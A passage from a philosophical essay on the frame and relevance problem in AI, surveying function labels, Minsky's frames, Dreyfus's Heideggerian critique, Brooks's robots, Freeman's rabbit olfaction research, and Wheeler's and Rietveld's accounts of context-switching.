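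A mental shortcut may likewise work because memory already keeps useful things close together. We would then need to explain how memory becomes organized that way when no one arranges it, as a person does when putting the salt by the stove.

### What a learned network changes

Networks that learn from experience offer a possible explanation, and they challenge the third premise most. Pinker illustrates this with a small network for interpreting a Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that people can see in two ways. Each unit in the network stands for a guess about one part of the drawing, such as "corner A is closer than corner B" or "corner G is hidden". Guesses strengthen each other if they fit together in a single solid object and weaken each other if they conflict. If the first guess gains strength, it strengthens the guess that G is hidden, which weakens the guess that G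 is showing. After many adjustments, the network settles on one consistent cube.

Each unit responds only to the units connected to it, but the outcome depends on the whole drawing. Pinker argues that similar networks could apply distant knowledge to a problem. Thinking of mercury as a liquid metal could activate what a person knows about water, including that it is liquid only at certain temperatures. The person could then infer that the same is true of mercury. The network reaches the fact about water through what the two substances have in common, without searching the rest of memory.

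Large language models are much bigger and work differently, but they also combine many local calculations into a result that can depend on the whole input. The amount of calculation for each word depends on the size of the network and the length of the text, and does not grow with the number of facts the model learned in training. The picture of a machine going through its beliefs one by one made Fodor's conclusion so plausible, but it doesn't fit these models.

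Fodor could answer that his target was classical computation, in which a program applies rules to sentence-like symbols. He dismissed the popular network models because they were bad at representing the logical structure of thoughts. Pinker agrees about those models but points out that researchers have also built hybrids of networks and structured symbols. Fodor's answer would also narrow his conclusion from computation in general to classical computation.

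Explaining relevance is harder than explaining context-sensitivity. A network's response to context depends on the strengths of its connections, and with different strengths it would respond just as quickly to the wrong things. In the Necker cube network, a designer decided which guesses support each other. In a language model, training sets the strengths, so a full explanation would have to include what the model learned and why that carries over to new situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions philosophers who argue that the frame problem also arises for networks.

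The first two premises also still hold. A current language model that reads about both the allergy and the goldenrod should easily connect them, since pollen allergies are widely written about. But an agent sent to the track to predict the winner would have to think to ask about one or the other. Training on thousands of past races would have taught it to check the jockeys' records and ignore the plants, which is the right policy for almost every race but not for this one.

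## Assigning functions to objects, and the presupposition objection

A household robot can ignore most facts about a hammer, but it needs the information that people use hammers to drive nails. One proposal for solving the relevance problem is for a designer to store each object with a label for its use, such as "used for hammering". Dreyfus calls these labels function predicates, a term he credits to the philosopher John Searle. When the robot has a goal, it treats only the objects with a function for that goal as relevant.

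One label per object is too few, because people use the same thing for different purposes. Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, gives the example "This hammer is my paperweight". The proposal therefore needs a relation with three places:

F(object, function, goal)

An object x is then relevant to a goal g if and only if there is some function f for which F(x, f, g) is true. Suppose the robot's database contains four entries:

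- F(hammer, drive nails, hang a picture)
- F(nail, hold the picture, hang a picture)
- F(hammer, weigh down paper, keep papers on the desk)
- F(stone, weigh down paper, keep papers on the desk)

If the robot has to hang a picture, it retrieves the hammer and nail and ignores the stone. If it has to stop papers from blowing off a desk, it retrieves the hammer and stone and ignores the nail. The hammer is physically the same in both cases. If the designer indexes the entries by goal, the robot also avoids the mistake of Dennett's R2D1, which had to examine each thing to ignore it.

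Even on its own terms, the proposal is incomplete, because it selects objects without specifying which of their features matter. The hammer's weight matters for holding down paper, but for driving a nail it also matters whether the head is loose. The designer could add entries for such features, but the list would become much longer.

The other gap is that things can matter without being useful. The bomb on R1's wagon has no function in fetching the battery, so no entry would alert the robot to it. A designer could add a list of hazards and obstacles, but even for hanging a picture, the list would have to include water pipes behind the wall, a baby asleep next door and a landlord who forbids nails.

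### Where functions come from

Searle wanted to explain how things like money, marriages and screwdrivers can exist in a world of physical particles, but his account also bears on how a robot could get its function labels. He distinguishes an object's intrinsic features, which it has whatever anyone thinks of it, from its observer-relative features, which depend on people's attitudes and purposes. For example, a stone's mass is intrinsic, but being a paperweight is observer-relative because the stone is a paperweight only if someone uses it or regards it as one.

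In Searle's view, all functions are observer-relative, including those in biology. Hearts pump blood, and this helps animals survive, whatever anyone thinks. But when we call pumping blood the heart's function, we assume that survival is valuable. If people thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one.

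A robot with a complete physical description of a hammer could therefore calculate how hard it would strike a nail, but it could not work out that the hammer was *for* striking nails. Someone has to supply that purpose. An object can also have a function and fail to perform it. Searle points out that safety valves are for preventing explosions even if they are too badly made to prevent any. A robot that relied only on function labels would fetch a broken hammer as readily as a good one.

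The philosopher Larry Wright had suggested a way to define functions without mentioning anyone's values. On his definition, an object's function is something it does that also explains why the object is there. For example, pumping blood is the function of hearts because hearts exist because they pump blood. A machine might discover such functions by tracing causes. Searle objects that colds spread cold germs and would not exist if they didn't, yet we would not ordinarily call spreading germs the function of a cold. An engineer may not mind departing from the ordinary meaning of "function", but Wright's definition also misses new uses, which is a bigger drawback for a robot. The first time someone uses a hammer to hold down a pile of papers, nothing in the hammer's history explains why it is useful there.

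### Minsky's frames

People rarely consider objects one at a time. They know what usually matters at a birthday party or in a restaurant. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) proposed giving machines the same knowledge by storing it in "frames", which are data structures for typical situations. (These are unrelated to the frame axioms of logic.) A frame has slots for the things one expects to find, and most slots have default values that the system assumes until it learns otherwise.

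Minsky's frame for an American child's birthday party includes Sunday-best clothes, balloons, a cake with candles, and games such as pin the tail on the donkey. The slot for the present has no default value, only conditions, such as that the host must like the present and the guest must buy and wrap it. The missing value directs the system's attention to choosing a present.

Minsky illustrates this with a story from Eugene Charniak's work on how computers could understand children's stories. Jane is invited to Jack's birthday party. She wonders if he would like a kite, then goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Most children understand that Jane cannot afford the kite, although the story mentions neither money nor a present. Minsky suggests that a frame's slots could be the questions that a situation usually raises, such as whether Jack will like the present and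 where the money will come from. The frame for piggy banks lists shaking as a way to get money out. A system with frames for birthday parties and piggy banks would treat the bank's silence as important and have no reason to consider its colour.

Minsky also described how a system would choose a frame. Partial evidence or an expectation suggests one, and the system tests whether it fits. The system's current goals determine which of the frame's conditions must match reality. If the match fails, a network that links similar frames supplies a replacement. Minsky doubted that the world was regular enough for ready-made questions to work smoothly every time, and he admitted that he had not explained how conditions are attached to the slots.

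In *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus (1998) uses another part of Charniak's story to show how hard it is to fill the frames. A friend warns the girl not to buy the kite because Jack already has one and "will make you take it back". A four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite, even though the friend has just mentioned the old one. Minsky proposed that "take it back" fits a slot in the frame for buying a present, and that this slot already refers to the new kite. Charniak relied more on the idea that someone who has a kite may not want another.

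Dreyfus asks which frame should contain the rule that people don't want two of the same thing. The rule isn't specific to birthdays, presents or household objects. It also doesn't hold for dollar bills, marbles or cookies, and these exceptions have exceptions too, since a child can have too many marbles.

### Pengi

In the 1980s, Phil Agre and David Chapman of MIT wrote Pengi, a program with no separate step for looking up what an object is for. It played the video game Pengo, in which the player and some penguins kick deadly blocks of ice at each other. A more conventional program might give every block a name and a position, then work out which blocks were useful or dangerous.

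Pengi used what Agre called deictic representations. Each one stands for a role in the player's activity, whatever object fills it. For example, such a program could have a representation for "the block I can kick now". Different blocks fill this role at different moments, and the program treats them all the same way. It never has to work out what a block is for, because it represents the block only by its use.

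Dreyfus thought Agre had understood something important about everyday action, but that Pengi avoided the relevance problem instead of solving it. When a block comes close to the player, a fixed rule determines the response, such as kicking it. The program doesn't learn, so its experience never changes what it treats as relevant. Agre and Chapman could write adequate rules because the game contains few kinds of things, all known to them beforehand. The same was true of the small closed worlds, or "micro-worlds", of the 1960s and early 1970s. According to Dreyfus, nobody managed to extend the programs written for those worlds to common sense.

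### Heidegger's hammer

Dreyfus's objection to function predicates comes from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. For a carpenter at work, a hammer belongs with nails and other equipment, with the purpose of building something, and with the carpenter's skill in using it. Heidegger called this way of being "readiness-to-hand". Describing the hammer as a lump of wood and metal with the extra property "used for hammering" leaves out all these connections. Dreyfus concludes that attaching a function to a meaningless fact only adds another meaningless fact.

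Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, makes the same point about chairs. Minsky had suggested that a program could identify an unusual chair as "something one can sit on". Dreyfus replies that this description also fits saddles, thrones and toilets. Chairs are useful for sitting because people get tired, have tables to sit at, and have knees that don't bend backwards like a flamingo's. A program can't just look for legs and a back either, because these come in so many shapes that people can recognize them only as parts of something they already take to be a chair.

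One could reply by adding the nails, the building and the tired people to the database as well. Searle's account seems to support this, because he says that a thing has a function only as part of a system defined partly by purposes and values. But he also thinks that people rely on a "Background" of abilities that they do not represent. One can therefore accept his account of functions without believing that a database of functions would enable a machine to judge what matters. Dreyfus also accused Searle of separating minds from nature, as Descartes had. Searle (2005) rejects the charge in *The Phenomenological Illusion*, arguing that minds are part of nature, but this dispute makes little difference to how one would design a robot.

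Adding facts makes the database more informative. A robot that knows about nails can work out that a hammer is of little use without them. But the robot also has to retrieve each new fact at the right time and ignore it at other times. "Used for hammering" is as true of a hammer on the dinner table as of one in the workshop. Likewise, R1 had the fact about the bomb in its memory but did not use it.

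This part of Heidegger's objection poses a definite engineering problem. The claim that the labels are meaningless is harder to assess, because it depends on what it takes for a fact to mean something to a machine. A robot that always fetched the right tool would have solved the practical problem, whether or not the tool meant anything to it.

### Dreyfus's regress

A frame groups the facts that matter in one kind of situation, so it helps with the retrieval problem only if the robot uses the right frame. Suppose a robot enters a room containing children, balloons and a cake. With the birthday frame, it would pay attention to the presents. But to choose that frame, it first has to recognize that it is at a birthday party and not at a school fair or in a bakery. So before it has a frame, it already has to look at the features that distinguish these situations and ignore the floor and the light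 switches.

The designer could write another frame listing the features that identify a party. The robot would then need to know when to use *that* frame, which might require yet another frame. Dreyfus thought that any program using frames would end up in "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts".

*Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* (Crease, 2019) describes a response from some AI enthusiasts. If a program for betting on horses overlooks allergies, the programmer puts a second frame around the first so that the program considers allergies when they are relevant. But this assumes the program can already determine when allergies are relevant, which is the problem it was supposed to solve.

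Dreyfus found the same difficulty in the "scripts" of Roger Schank, a researcher at Yale. Schank's restaurant script lists the normal steps of entering, ordering, eating and leaving, so that a program can fill in steps a story omits. But people also go into restaurants to make a phone call, look for a job, retrieve something they lost or leave a bomb. Schank suggested marking the script so that the program would not apply it to a delivery. Dreyfus thought it implausible that anyone could mark it for every other reason to enter a restaurant without eating.

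Sometimes the regress is circular, which Dreyfus called the "circularity of relevance". A system has to identify what sort of situation it is in before it can determine which features matter. But it has to recall relevant past situations to identify the current one, which requires it to have already determined what is relevant.

He illustrates this with a baseball manager who has a computer full of statistics. Late in a game, the manager replaces one batter with another, who wins the game with a home run. The team's owner complains anyway, because the replacement had the lower batting average. The manager answers that the replacement had the higher average in day games, and this was a day game. The owner points out that the replacement did worse against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. They could go on for as long as the computer had statistics, and after each new one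 they would still have to decide which ones to go by.

With records of enough past games, a statistician could use a model to estimate how much each factor matters and combine them all, rather than having to choose a single figure. This is a better answer than Dreyfus allows, but it works only for recorded factors. If the batter had slept badly and no one kept records of sleep, the model could not take that into account.

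### Three forms of the presupposition objection

All these criticisms are instances of the presupposition objection, which is that a proposed solution relies on a judgement of relevance that it was meant to explain. The objection has three forms, which apply to different versions of the proposal.

| Form | What the proposal presupposes | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Circular definition | It defines relevance by a notion that itself means relevance | "Relevant" as "having a function for the goal", if that only means "bearing on the goal" |
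| Regress of selection | Whatever selects the relevant facts needs a further selector to tell it which context it is in | Frames and scripts |
| Pre-selected candidates | A designer has already chosen the short list of features from which the system picks | Stored function labels, Pengi and the micro-worlds |

A circular definition of relevance is a fault in a theory, but not necessarily in a machine. If the entries for the hammer and the stone are correct, the robot can use them even if its designer defines relevance badly. But the definition does not explain why those entries are correct.

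The designer could try to define functions by their effects, so that an object has a function for a goal if it contributes causally to reaching it. This avoids the circularity but includes far too much, since the wall, gravity and the power station all contribute to hanging a picture. Searle finds a similar dilemma in every attempt to define functions. If functions are merely causes, nothing distinguishes them from other causes, and if they also depend on values, someone has to hold those values.

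The designer could instead call an object relevant whenever the database has an entry linking it to the goal. This test is clear, any program can apply it, and it avoids the circular definition. But an object then counts as relevant only if the designer happened to link it to the goal in advance.

For the machine itself, a regress of selection is a more serious problem than a pre-selected list of candidates. If every selection required the robot to complete another one first, it could never begin. A pre-selected list causes trouble only when something outside it matters, and such a list made it possible for Pengi to play Pengo. But as long as the list contains everything that matters, the system's success is mainly evidence of its designer's good judgement.

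### Whether recognition needs another rule

The regress arises only if every act of recognition depends on another act of the same kind. The University of Houston notes on Dreyfus include a related argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A rule for recognizing plants might mention leaves, bark and the colour green. Following it would require further rules for recognizing leaves and bark, and so on. Since this can't continue forever, a person must eventually recognize something without a rule, and they might recognize plants that way too.

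This is a good argument against the idea that people consult a rule at every step. It also implies that a regress can end. A smoke alarm has no rule for when to apply its rule about smoke, because smoke particles act directly on its sensor. Similarly, a trained neural network could respond to the children, balloons and cake as a party without first consulting a frame for recognizing parties. Dreyfus thought that people, too, normally respond to a situation directly, through bodily skill.

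Minsky's scheme can also avoid the regress. The system doesn't need to prove that its frame is right, because it can guess from partial evidence and change the frame if it doesn't fit. Dreyfus considers a program like this that would follow a restaurant script until something in the story contradicted it. He accepts that this would be more manageable than marking the script with every exception, but he doubts that people read this way. If someone in a story goes into a restaurant to find a lost umbrella, we don't need to see the waitress fail to bring a menu before we stop expecting them to eat.

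That is an objection to Minsky's scheme as a theory of human thought, and a machine could work differently. But even in a machine, guessing and correcting works only if the system can detect when its guess is wrong. R1 might have used a frame for fetching an object from a locked room, and the room, the key, the battery and the wagon would all have fitted it. Unless the frame had a slot for dangerous things on the wagon, the bomb would not have caused a mismatch, and R1 would have kept the frame until the explosion.

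A trained response can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Dreyfus tells a story about an army project to train a network to detect tanks hidden among trees. The network did very well, even on photographs it had not seen before, but failed on a new set taken in the same forest. Someone eventually noticed that all the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

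This story may be a legend, but a network can make this mistake whenever two features always occur together in its training examples. The network responds to the wrong feature, but this creates no regress, because it does not need another network to select the feature for it. Dreyfus concluded that in this kind of training, the person who chooses the examples supplies the intelligence.

A system can also learn from rewards, without anyone labelling examples for it. Chapman later developed such a method with Leslie Kaelbling. Their program starts by treating every feature as irrelevant. It keeps statistics on each feature and treats one as relevant if its value seems to make a significant difference to the results, so the designer no longer has to decide which features matter.

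Dreyfus had three objections to this method. A feature may matter only in combination with others, as the goldenrod did at the racetrack, so the program would need statistics on a huge number of combinations. A feature may also matter only in some situations, so the program would need separate statistics for each situation. Finally, the program selects from a list of features that a designer supplied, and it cannot add one that is missing. More data and computing power would help with the first two problems but not the third.

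Later systems have had far fewer of these restrictions. Dreyfus argued that Schank's program did not understand restaurants unless it could say whether the waitress was wearing clothes, whether she walked forwards or backwards, and whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. Current language models answer such questions easily, although nobody wrote them a restaurant script. The regress is therefore a strong argument against programs that choose every frame using another frame, but not against machines in general. Language models also do not choose from a short list of features, since they can respond to anything someone describes to them. However, the person who writes the description still decides which parts of the situation to mention.

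### Responding to relevance without representing it

Function labels, frames and Pengi's roles are all representations, inside the machine, of what matters. In *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, Miracchi (2020) argues that the usual interpretation of the frame problem wrongly assumes that a solution must use such representations. The assumption comes from the computational theory of mind, which implies that an engineer who wants a machine to use relevant information must find a way to represent which things are relevant to which.

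Miracchi distinguishes representing relevance from being *sensitive* to it. A system is sensitive to relevance if what it does depends on what matters. To represent relevance, it also needs an internal state that stands for the fact that something matters. R2D1's labels were states of this kind, but they did not help it act in time.

She compares sensitivity to relevance with how an animal keeps its body temperature steady. Many mechanisms contribute, and if one fails, another usually compensates. The whole animal regulates its temperature by coordinating these mechanisms, and none of them can be identified with that regulation. An agent as a whole might likewise respond to what matters even if none of its parts represented relevance.

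Her evidence comes from six examples of legged robots, which she analysed with two colleagues. The robots use "affordances", the psychologist James Gibson's term for the possibilities for action that an environment offers. A firm slope, for example, affords climbing. Most of the robots used affordances without explicitly representing them. In two of the examples, the robot represented some affordances at the most abstract level of its control system, but this worked only because lower levels used other affordances without representing them.

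These examples support the claim that a system can use what matters without representing it as relevant. Miracchi also makes the much stronger claim that computation alone can only imitate sensitivity to meaning, and only under tightly controlled conditions. She considers the rule that if a colleague invites you to dinner, you should not arrive empty-handed. The invitation may come in an email or a conversation, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. The same words might not be an invitation if the colleague wants advice on how to invite someone else. A bottle of wine isn't a gift if you bought it on the way and mean to keep it.

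No short list of words and movements can capture this rule. Miracchi concludes that no formal algorithm can follow it, because an algorithm responds only to the form of its inputs. But an algorithm does not have to be a short list. A current language model can usually tell an invitation from a request for help in writing one, using only the text and what it learned in training. Miracchi could reply that the model only imitates understanding. However, she cites the failures of AI systems in new situations as evidence that imitation differs from understanding, and that evidence has become much weaker since 2020.

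Miracchi's more modest claim does not depend on whether computation can amount to understanding. If a system can be sensitive to relevance without representing it, then it doesn't need a stored fact about when each of its other facts is relevant, and Dreyfus's regress doesn't begin. But this does not explain how the system comes to respond to the right things. Miracchi writes that triggering the right algorithm in the right situation takes substantial work, and explaining how a system does this is the relevance problem again. She doesn't promise a general explanation, only that researchers may be able to explain how a particular agent manages in its usual surroundings.

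A designer can also pre-select candidates without writing any of them down. When engineers choose a legged robot's legs, its sensors and the way it adjusts its steps, they largely determine which features of the ground can affect it. The robot may climb slopes very well without representing them. But if its sensors detect only the ground, it will walk past the bomb.

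## Relevance as the pull of a situation on a skilled body

Dreyfus thought that people usually respond to what matters without first judging that it matters. He took this view from Heidegger and from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who both denied that we begin with neutral facts and then work out their significance. In a passage Wheeler quotes, Heidegger says that we hear a motorcycle or a creaking wagon, and that hearing only a "pure noise" takes unusual effort. If this is right, Dreyfus's regress never begins for people, because they don't start with meaningless facts that need a rule to make them relevant.

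Dreyfus describes how this works in a classroom. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners and the chalk marks on the desks, but pays attention to the marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, the teacher feels drawn to open a window. The teacher also takes for granted that writing on the board has no effect on the windows, even if the words are "open windows", so doesn't need to check.

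In Gibson's terms, the windows afford opening all day. In *Context-switching and responsiveness to real relevance*, the philosopher Erik Rietveld reserves the word "solicitation" for a relevant affordance that a person responds to. The windows therefore solicit opening only when the room is too warm. The word describes how the situation feels to someone acting in it and doesn't attribute desires to the windows.

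Merleau-Ponty also thought that people constantly move towards a better hold on their situation, which philosophers call maximal or optimal grip. In a gallery, for example, people step back from a large painting and lean towards a small one until they can see it well. According to Dreyfus, they feel a tension when they are too near or too far and move to relieve it, without calculating the right distance beforehand. He compares this with a radio beacon that signals a pilot only when the plane strays off course, and more strongly the further it strays. The pilot can get back on course by steering so that the signal weakens.

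The comparison shows how someone could reach a goal without a mental picture of it. But an engineer had to choose the plane's course, and nobody sets the right distance for looking at a painting. According to Merleau-Ponty, people learn what to respond to, and this learning changes how things look to them. For example, a newcomer to a city at first sees a row of similar streets, and after living there sees the way home. When a response turns out badly, or the situation doesn't clearly call for any one response, the learner starts to notice finer differences. Merleau-Ponty used the term "intentional arc" for this feedback between a person's skills and how the world looks to them.

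All this describes experience, and experience is a poor guide to what the brain does. The teacher might feel drawn to the window because the brain has just finished a long calculation that the teacher didn't notice. Wheeler accepts much of Dreyfus's description, but says it cannot satisfy a scientist until someone explains how a physical mechanism could work this way.

### Brooks's robots

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots that seemed to fit the description. Earlier robots planned their movements using a stored model of their surroundings, which went out of date whenever something moved. Brooks, whose slogan was "the best model of the world is the world itself", gave his robots no such model and had them continually check their sensors instead.

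This avoids the difficulty with the spoon in the tea-cup, because a robot like Brooks's has no stored location to correct. If it needed the spoon, it would look for it.

Dreyfus called this an important advance, but he concluded that Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve" the problem. They respond to a few fixed features that their sensors can detect, in the same way whatever else is going on. They also don't learn, so nothing new can become relevant to them. The objection about pre-selected candidates applies here too, except that the designer selects the features by choosing sensors and reflexes instead of writing a list.

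Brooks compared his robots to simple animals and hoped to work up from there. He and Dennett soon began work on Cog, a humanoid robot meant to speak, coordinate its eyes and protect itself. Dreyfus reports that Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told Dreyfus that the project had made progress on every goal, though more slowly than expected, and had lacked graduate students. Dreyfus blamed the assumption that human intelligence is insect intelligence with more added. His brother compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards flying to the moon. One understaffed project's failure can't settle whether that assumption is wrong, but it shows that the step from insects to people was much harder than Brooks and Dennett had expected.

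### How a rabbit recognizes a smell

Dreyfus found a more promising mechanism in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's research on rabbits. A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food. Finding food strengthens the connections between neurons that were active together in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that receives signals from the nose. The next time the rabbit is hungry and smells something similar, activity across the whole bulb shifts into a distinctive pattern. This pattern prepares the rabbit to act, for example by eating a carrot or carrying it off. If the action goes worse than expected, the activity switches to another pattern and the rabbit tries something else.

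Each pattern corresponds to an attractor, a state that a system settles into from many starting points. The starting points that lead to the same attractor are its basin. Freeman (1991), in *The Physiology of Perception*, compares this settling to a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it is dropped. One can picture everything the rabbit has learned to smell as a landscape with many such bowls.

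This would let the rabbit recognize a smell even though turbulent air in its nose makes the same smell excite different receptors from one sniff to the next. If all these signals start the activity somewhere in the same basin, the bulb ends up in the same pattern. The rabbit also doesn't have to compare the smell with each one it remembers, because the activity settles into one basin as a ball rolls into a bowl. Dennett's R2D1, by contrast, had to check implications one by one.

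The rabbit's needs affect the process before any smell arrives. Freeman found that neurons in the bulb respond more strongly to input when an animal is hungry, thirsty, sexually aroused or threatened. He also proposed a more selective preparation called preafference, in which other parts of the brain make the senses more responsive to particular things. Rietveld quotes Dreyfus's example of a male animal that has just eaten and is ready to mate, which becomes less sensitive to the smell of food and more sensitive to the smell of females.

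In Freeman's model, learning a new smell adds an attractor and slightly changes all the others. Dreyfus contrasted this with conventional computer memory, which can store a new item without altering the old ones. In the model, everything the rabbit has learned affects how it responds to each smell, so it doesn't have to retrieve the relevant memories separately.

### What the recordings showed

*How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world* (Skarda and Freeman, 1987) describes experiments on five thirsty rabbits, each with 64 electrodes on the surface of its left olfactory bulb. The rabbits learned to lick in response to one odour, which came two seconds before water, and only to sniff at a second odour, which came without water. The experiments did not involve carrots or free exploration.

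The electrodes all picked up the same wave of electrical activity, but its strength varied across the bulb. In four of the rabbits, the map of these strengths identified the odour far more often than chance. The fifth rabbit's maps did not, and this rabbit had also failed to respond differently to the two odours.

The maps depended on more than the chemicals in the air. A rabbit trained on the smell of sawdust produced a consistent map for it, but after the rabbit learned to recognize banana, sawdust produced a different map. The maps also changed when the experimenters stopped giving water after an odour that had previously predicted it. This is good evidence that activity in the bulb reflects what the animal has learned about a smell, but the size of the effect is less clear. Freeman wrote in 1991 that changing the reward changed the map "strikingly", but Skarda and Freeman had measured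 the shift across the whole set of maps as only 7 per cent of the variation between sessions in which the training stayed the same.

The attractors are an interpretation of these recordings. Skarda and Freeman describe their pictures of the landscape as hypothetical, and Freeman writes that "we think" the brain has an attractor for each odour an animal can distinguish. They support the idea with a computer model of the olfactory system, whose activity closely resembled the real recordings. When the model learned a new odour, its maps for the old ones changed, as the rabbits' had. Based on the model, strengthening connections by 25 to 40 per cent could make the bulb 40,000 times more sensitive to a learned odour. Such a mechanism could therefore produce the recordings, but other mechanisms might too.

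Dreyfus also interprets the patterns as not representing anything. Skarda and Freeman write that the patterns contain information specific to each odour, which many scientists would call a representation. This dispute matters more for Heidegger's philosophy than for the relevance problem, because either way the patterns would explain how past rewards can affect what an animal responds to without any search through its memory.

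### Relevance within and across contexts

Wheeler distinguishes the intra-context frame problem, which concerns relevance within one context, from the inter-context frame problem, which concerns relevance across many. He thinks each needs its own mechanism.

Wheeler's example of relevance within a context is a female cricket looking for a mate, whose behaviour Barbara Webb modelled with a robot. The cricket's eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer to a sound, so she can find a singing male by moving towards that side. The neurons that connect her ears to her movements respond only to the rhythm of her own species' song. Other sounds don't make her move, so she never has to work out which sound is relevant. Wheeler concludes that such a mechanism doesn't need to identify its context, because it works only in the right one.

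He also disagrees with Dreyfus that representations always raise the relevance problem. Franceschini and colleagues built a robot that moves towards a light while avoiding obstacles. Before each movement, it makes a temporary map of directions to avoid, using what it detected during the previous movement. The map is a representation, but it contains only what the robot needs for its next movement, so the robot doesn't have to search it for relevant facts.

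No collection of such specialised mechanisms explains how an animal or robot adapts to a context that none of them fits. Wheeler proposes to explain this with what the philosopher Andy Clark called continuous reciprocal causation, in which many parts of a system affect one another at the same time and what each part does can change radically as a result. The system can therefore reorganise itself without a central controller choosing a new arrangement. Wheeler thinks the brain Freeman describes works this way.

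His other example is the GasNet, an artificial neural network whose units exchange signals and also release a simulated gas. The gas spreads through the network and changes how nearby units respond, and the units' activity affects how much gas they release. Researchers have used GasNets to control robots in simple tasks, such as finding a target or telling two shapes apart. Wheeler admits the evidence is "far from decisive" that such systems could adapt to an open-ended range of contexts.

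The proposal lacks evidence, but its bigger gap is that it doesn't explain why a brain reorganizes itself in a useful way. Mutual influence may explain how a brain can reorganize itself, but the parts of a storm also continually affect one another, and a storm doesn't adapt to what matters. Wheeler says that evolution or learning must first tune the system, so most of the explanation would have to come from how they tune it.

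### Switching from typing to drinking

Rietveld gives a more detailed account of how people switch between activities. Someone typing at a desk may have a glass of water, an apple and unread email within reach. Typing is in the foreground of their experience, but the possibilities of drinking, eating and reading email remain at the edge, and each can make the body slightly ready to act. When the person is thirsty, the readiness to drink can become strong enough that they reach for the glass without deciding to stop typing.

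Dreyfus likewise thought that situations that mattered in the past stay on the horizon of a person's experience and can draw their attention. He connected this with Freeman's claim that the landscape of attractors collapses and re-forms with every sniff, a process that would keep an animal from getting stuck in one activity.

Rietveld supports his account with the example of utilization behaviour, a neurological condition that can follow frontal lobe damage. People with this condition use familiar objects whenever they see them. One man began to undress on seeing a bed in someone else's house. Another said he was no longer thirsty but kept pouring and drinking water. They used the objects competently, but at the wrong time. The usual explanation is that the damage affects a system for self-initiated action, which normally restrains another system that responds to objects. Rietveld suggests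 that it may also disrupt preafference, so that the person's needs no longer affect which objects attract their attention.

He uses these cases against Wheeler's distinction. A cricket that followed the male's song while starving, or while a predator approached, would not be responding to what mattered. Making a bed properly is also the wrong thing to do if the house is on fire. Wheeler could reply that the context of making a bed includes whose bed it is and whether there is a fire. But he would then have to add the person's tiredness, their need for the toilet and so on, until the context included the whole situation.

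Rietveld is right that someone can't judge what matters by looking at only part of a situation. But his patients show that people can still act well within an activity after losing the ability to tell when that activity is appropriate. Wheeler's distinction is therefore still useful for describing how a person or robot fails, even if healthy people use both abilities together.

### Responding to something new

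The main objection to all these accounts is that they explain familiar cases best. An attractor forms through past experience, but a system most needs to work out what is relevant when its experience doesn't cover the situation.

In Skarda and Freeman's model, an unfamiliar odour produces irregular activity that doesn't settle into a consistent pattern. A new attractor forms only if the animal meets the odour repeatedly and gets a reward. The irregular activity is still useful, because it lets the animal tell that a smell is new as quickly as it can recognize an old one. The animal could then approach cautiously or investigate. But the model doesn't explain how the animal could tell whether the new smell matters before learning from the consequences. Such learning would not have helped Dennett's R1, which had only one chance to notice the bomb.

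Some new cases are only partly new, however. A slightly different carrot smell would probably fall into the old basin. The harder cases combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way. In one of Dreyfus's examples, a bettor learns that a jockey has just had a fight with the horse's owner. The bettor may know a lot about races and quarrels without ever having had to consider them together.

Dreyfus admitted that people's ability to see the relevance of such facts "seems magical", because anything might be relevant to anything else. He thought the mystery would disappear once we stopped picturing people as computers searching through facts. In a later version of his essay, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that our "background familiarity with how things in the world behave" allows us to "step back and figure out what is relevant and how".

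The encyclopedia objects that Dreyfus doesn't explain how people figure this out. Familiarity with angry people probably helps the bettor see that the jockey might not try to win, but the bettor has to apply that knowledge to a horse race, and the original problem was to explain how people apply the right knowledge. Stepping back to figure something out is also unlike the direct, skilled response that Dreyfus used to explain the classroom. His theory therefore explains least about the cases that Fodor found most puzzling. Dreyfus also claimed only that people recognize such facts when they come across them, which is easier than thinking to ask whether the jockey has had a fight.

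Dreyfus was more worried about the machine's lack of a human body. The rabbit learns which smells matter because some lead to things it needs. Dreyfus concluded that a machine based on Freeman's model would need a detailed model of a human body, with our desires, pains, ways of moving and cultural background, before it could learn to act intelligently in our world. An engineer could instead program a reward for finding carrots, but then the engineer would have decided that carrots matter.

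## Relevance as grounded in an organism's own needs

A rabbit dies without food, so food matters to it regardless of what an engineer or anyone else decides. Several philosophers and biologists believe that all relevance begins with needs like this, and some conclude that no computer program could fully match the rabbit's ability to determine what matters.

John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, uses the term "relevance realization" for the ongoing process by which an agent comes to treat some things as mattering. Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards argued in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (2012) that explaining this process is a problem throughout cognitive science, and that it is becoming the test of what counts as cognition.

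### A theory of the process but not of relevance

Vervaeke thinks there can be a theory of how agents realize relevance, but not a theory of relevance itself. His reason, according to *Ep. 30*, notes on one of his lectures, is that relevant things lack the shared properties science needs in order to generalize. A chemist who studies one piece of gold learns about all gold, because every piece has the properties that make it gold. But the bomb on R1's wagon and the goldenrod at the racetrack share nothing except that each mattered to someone at some moment, so studying the bomb teaches us nothing about the goldenrod. The goldenrod also stops mattering if another jockey takes over.

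He compares relevance with biological fitness. No trait makes an animal fit everywhere. Thick fur, for example, helps in the Arctic but harms in a desert. Darwin explained how variation and selection keep producing animals that suit the places they live in, and he didn't need a list of fit traits to do it. Like fitness, relevance depends on both the organism and its surroundings. A single-celled paramecium has to drill through water as if it were thick syrup, while a porpoise hardly notices the water's thickness.

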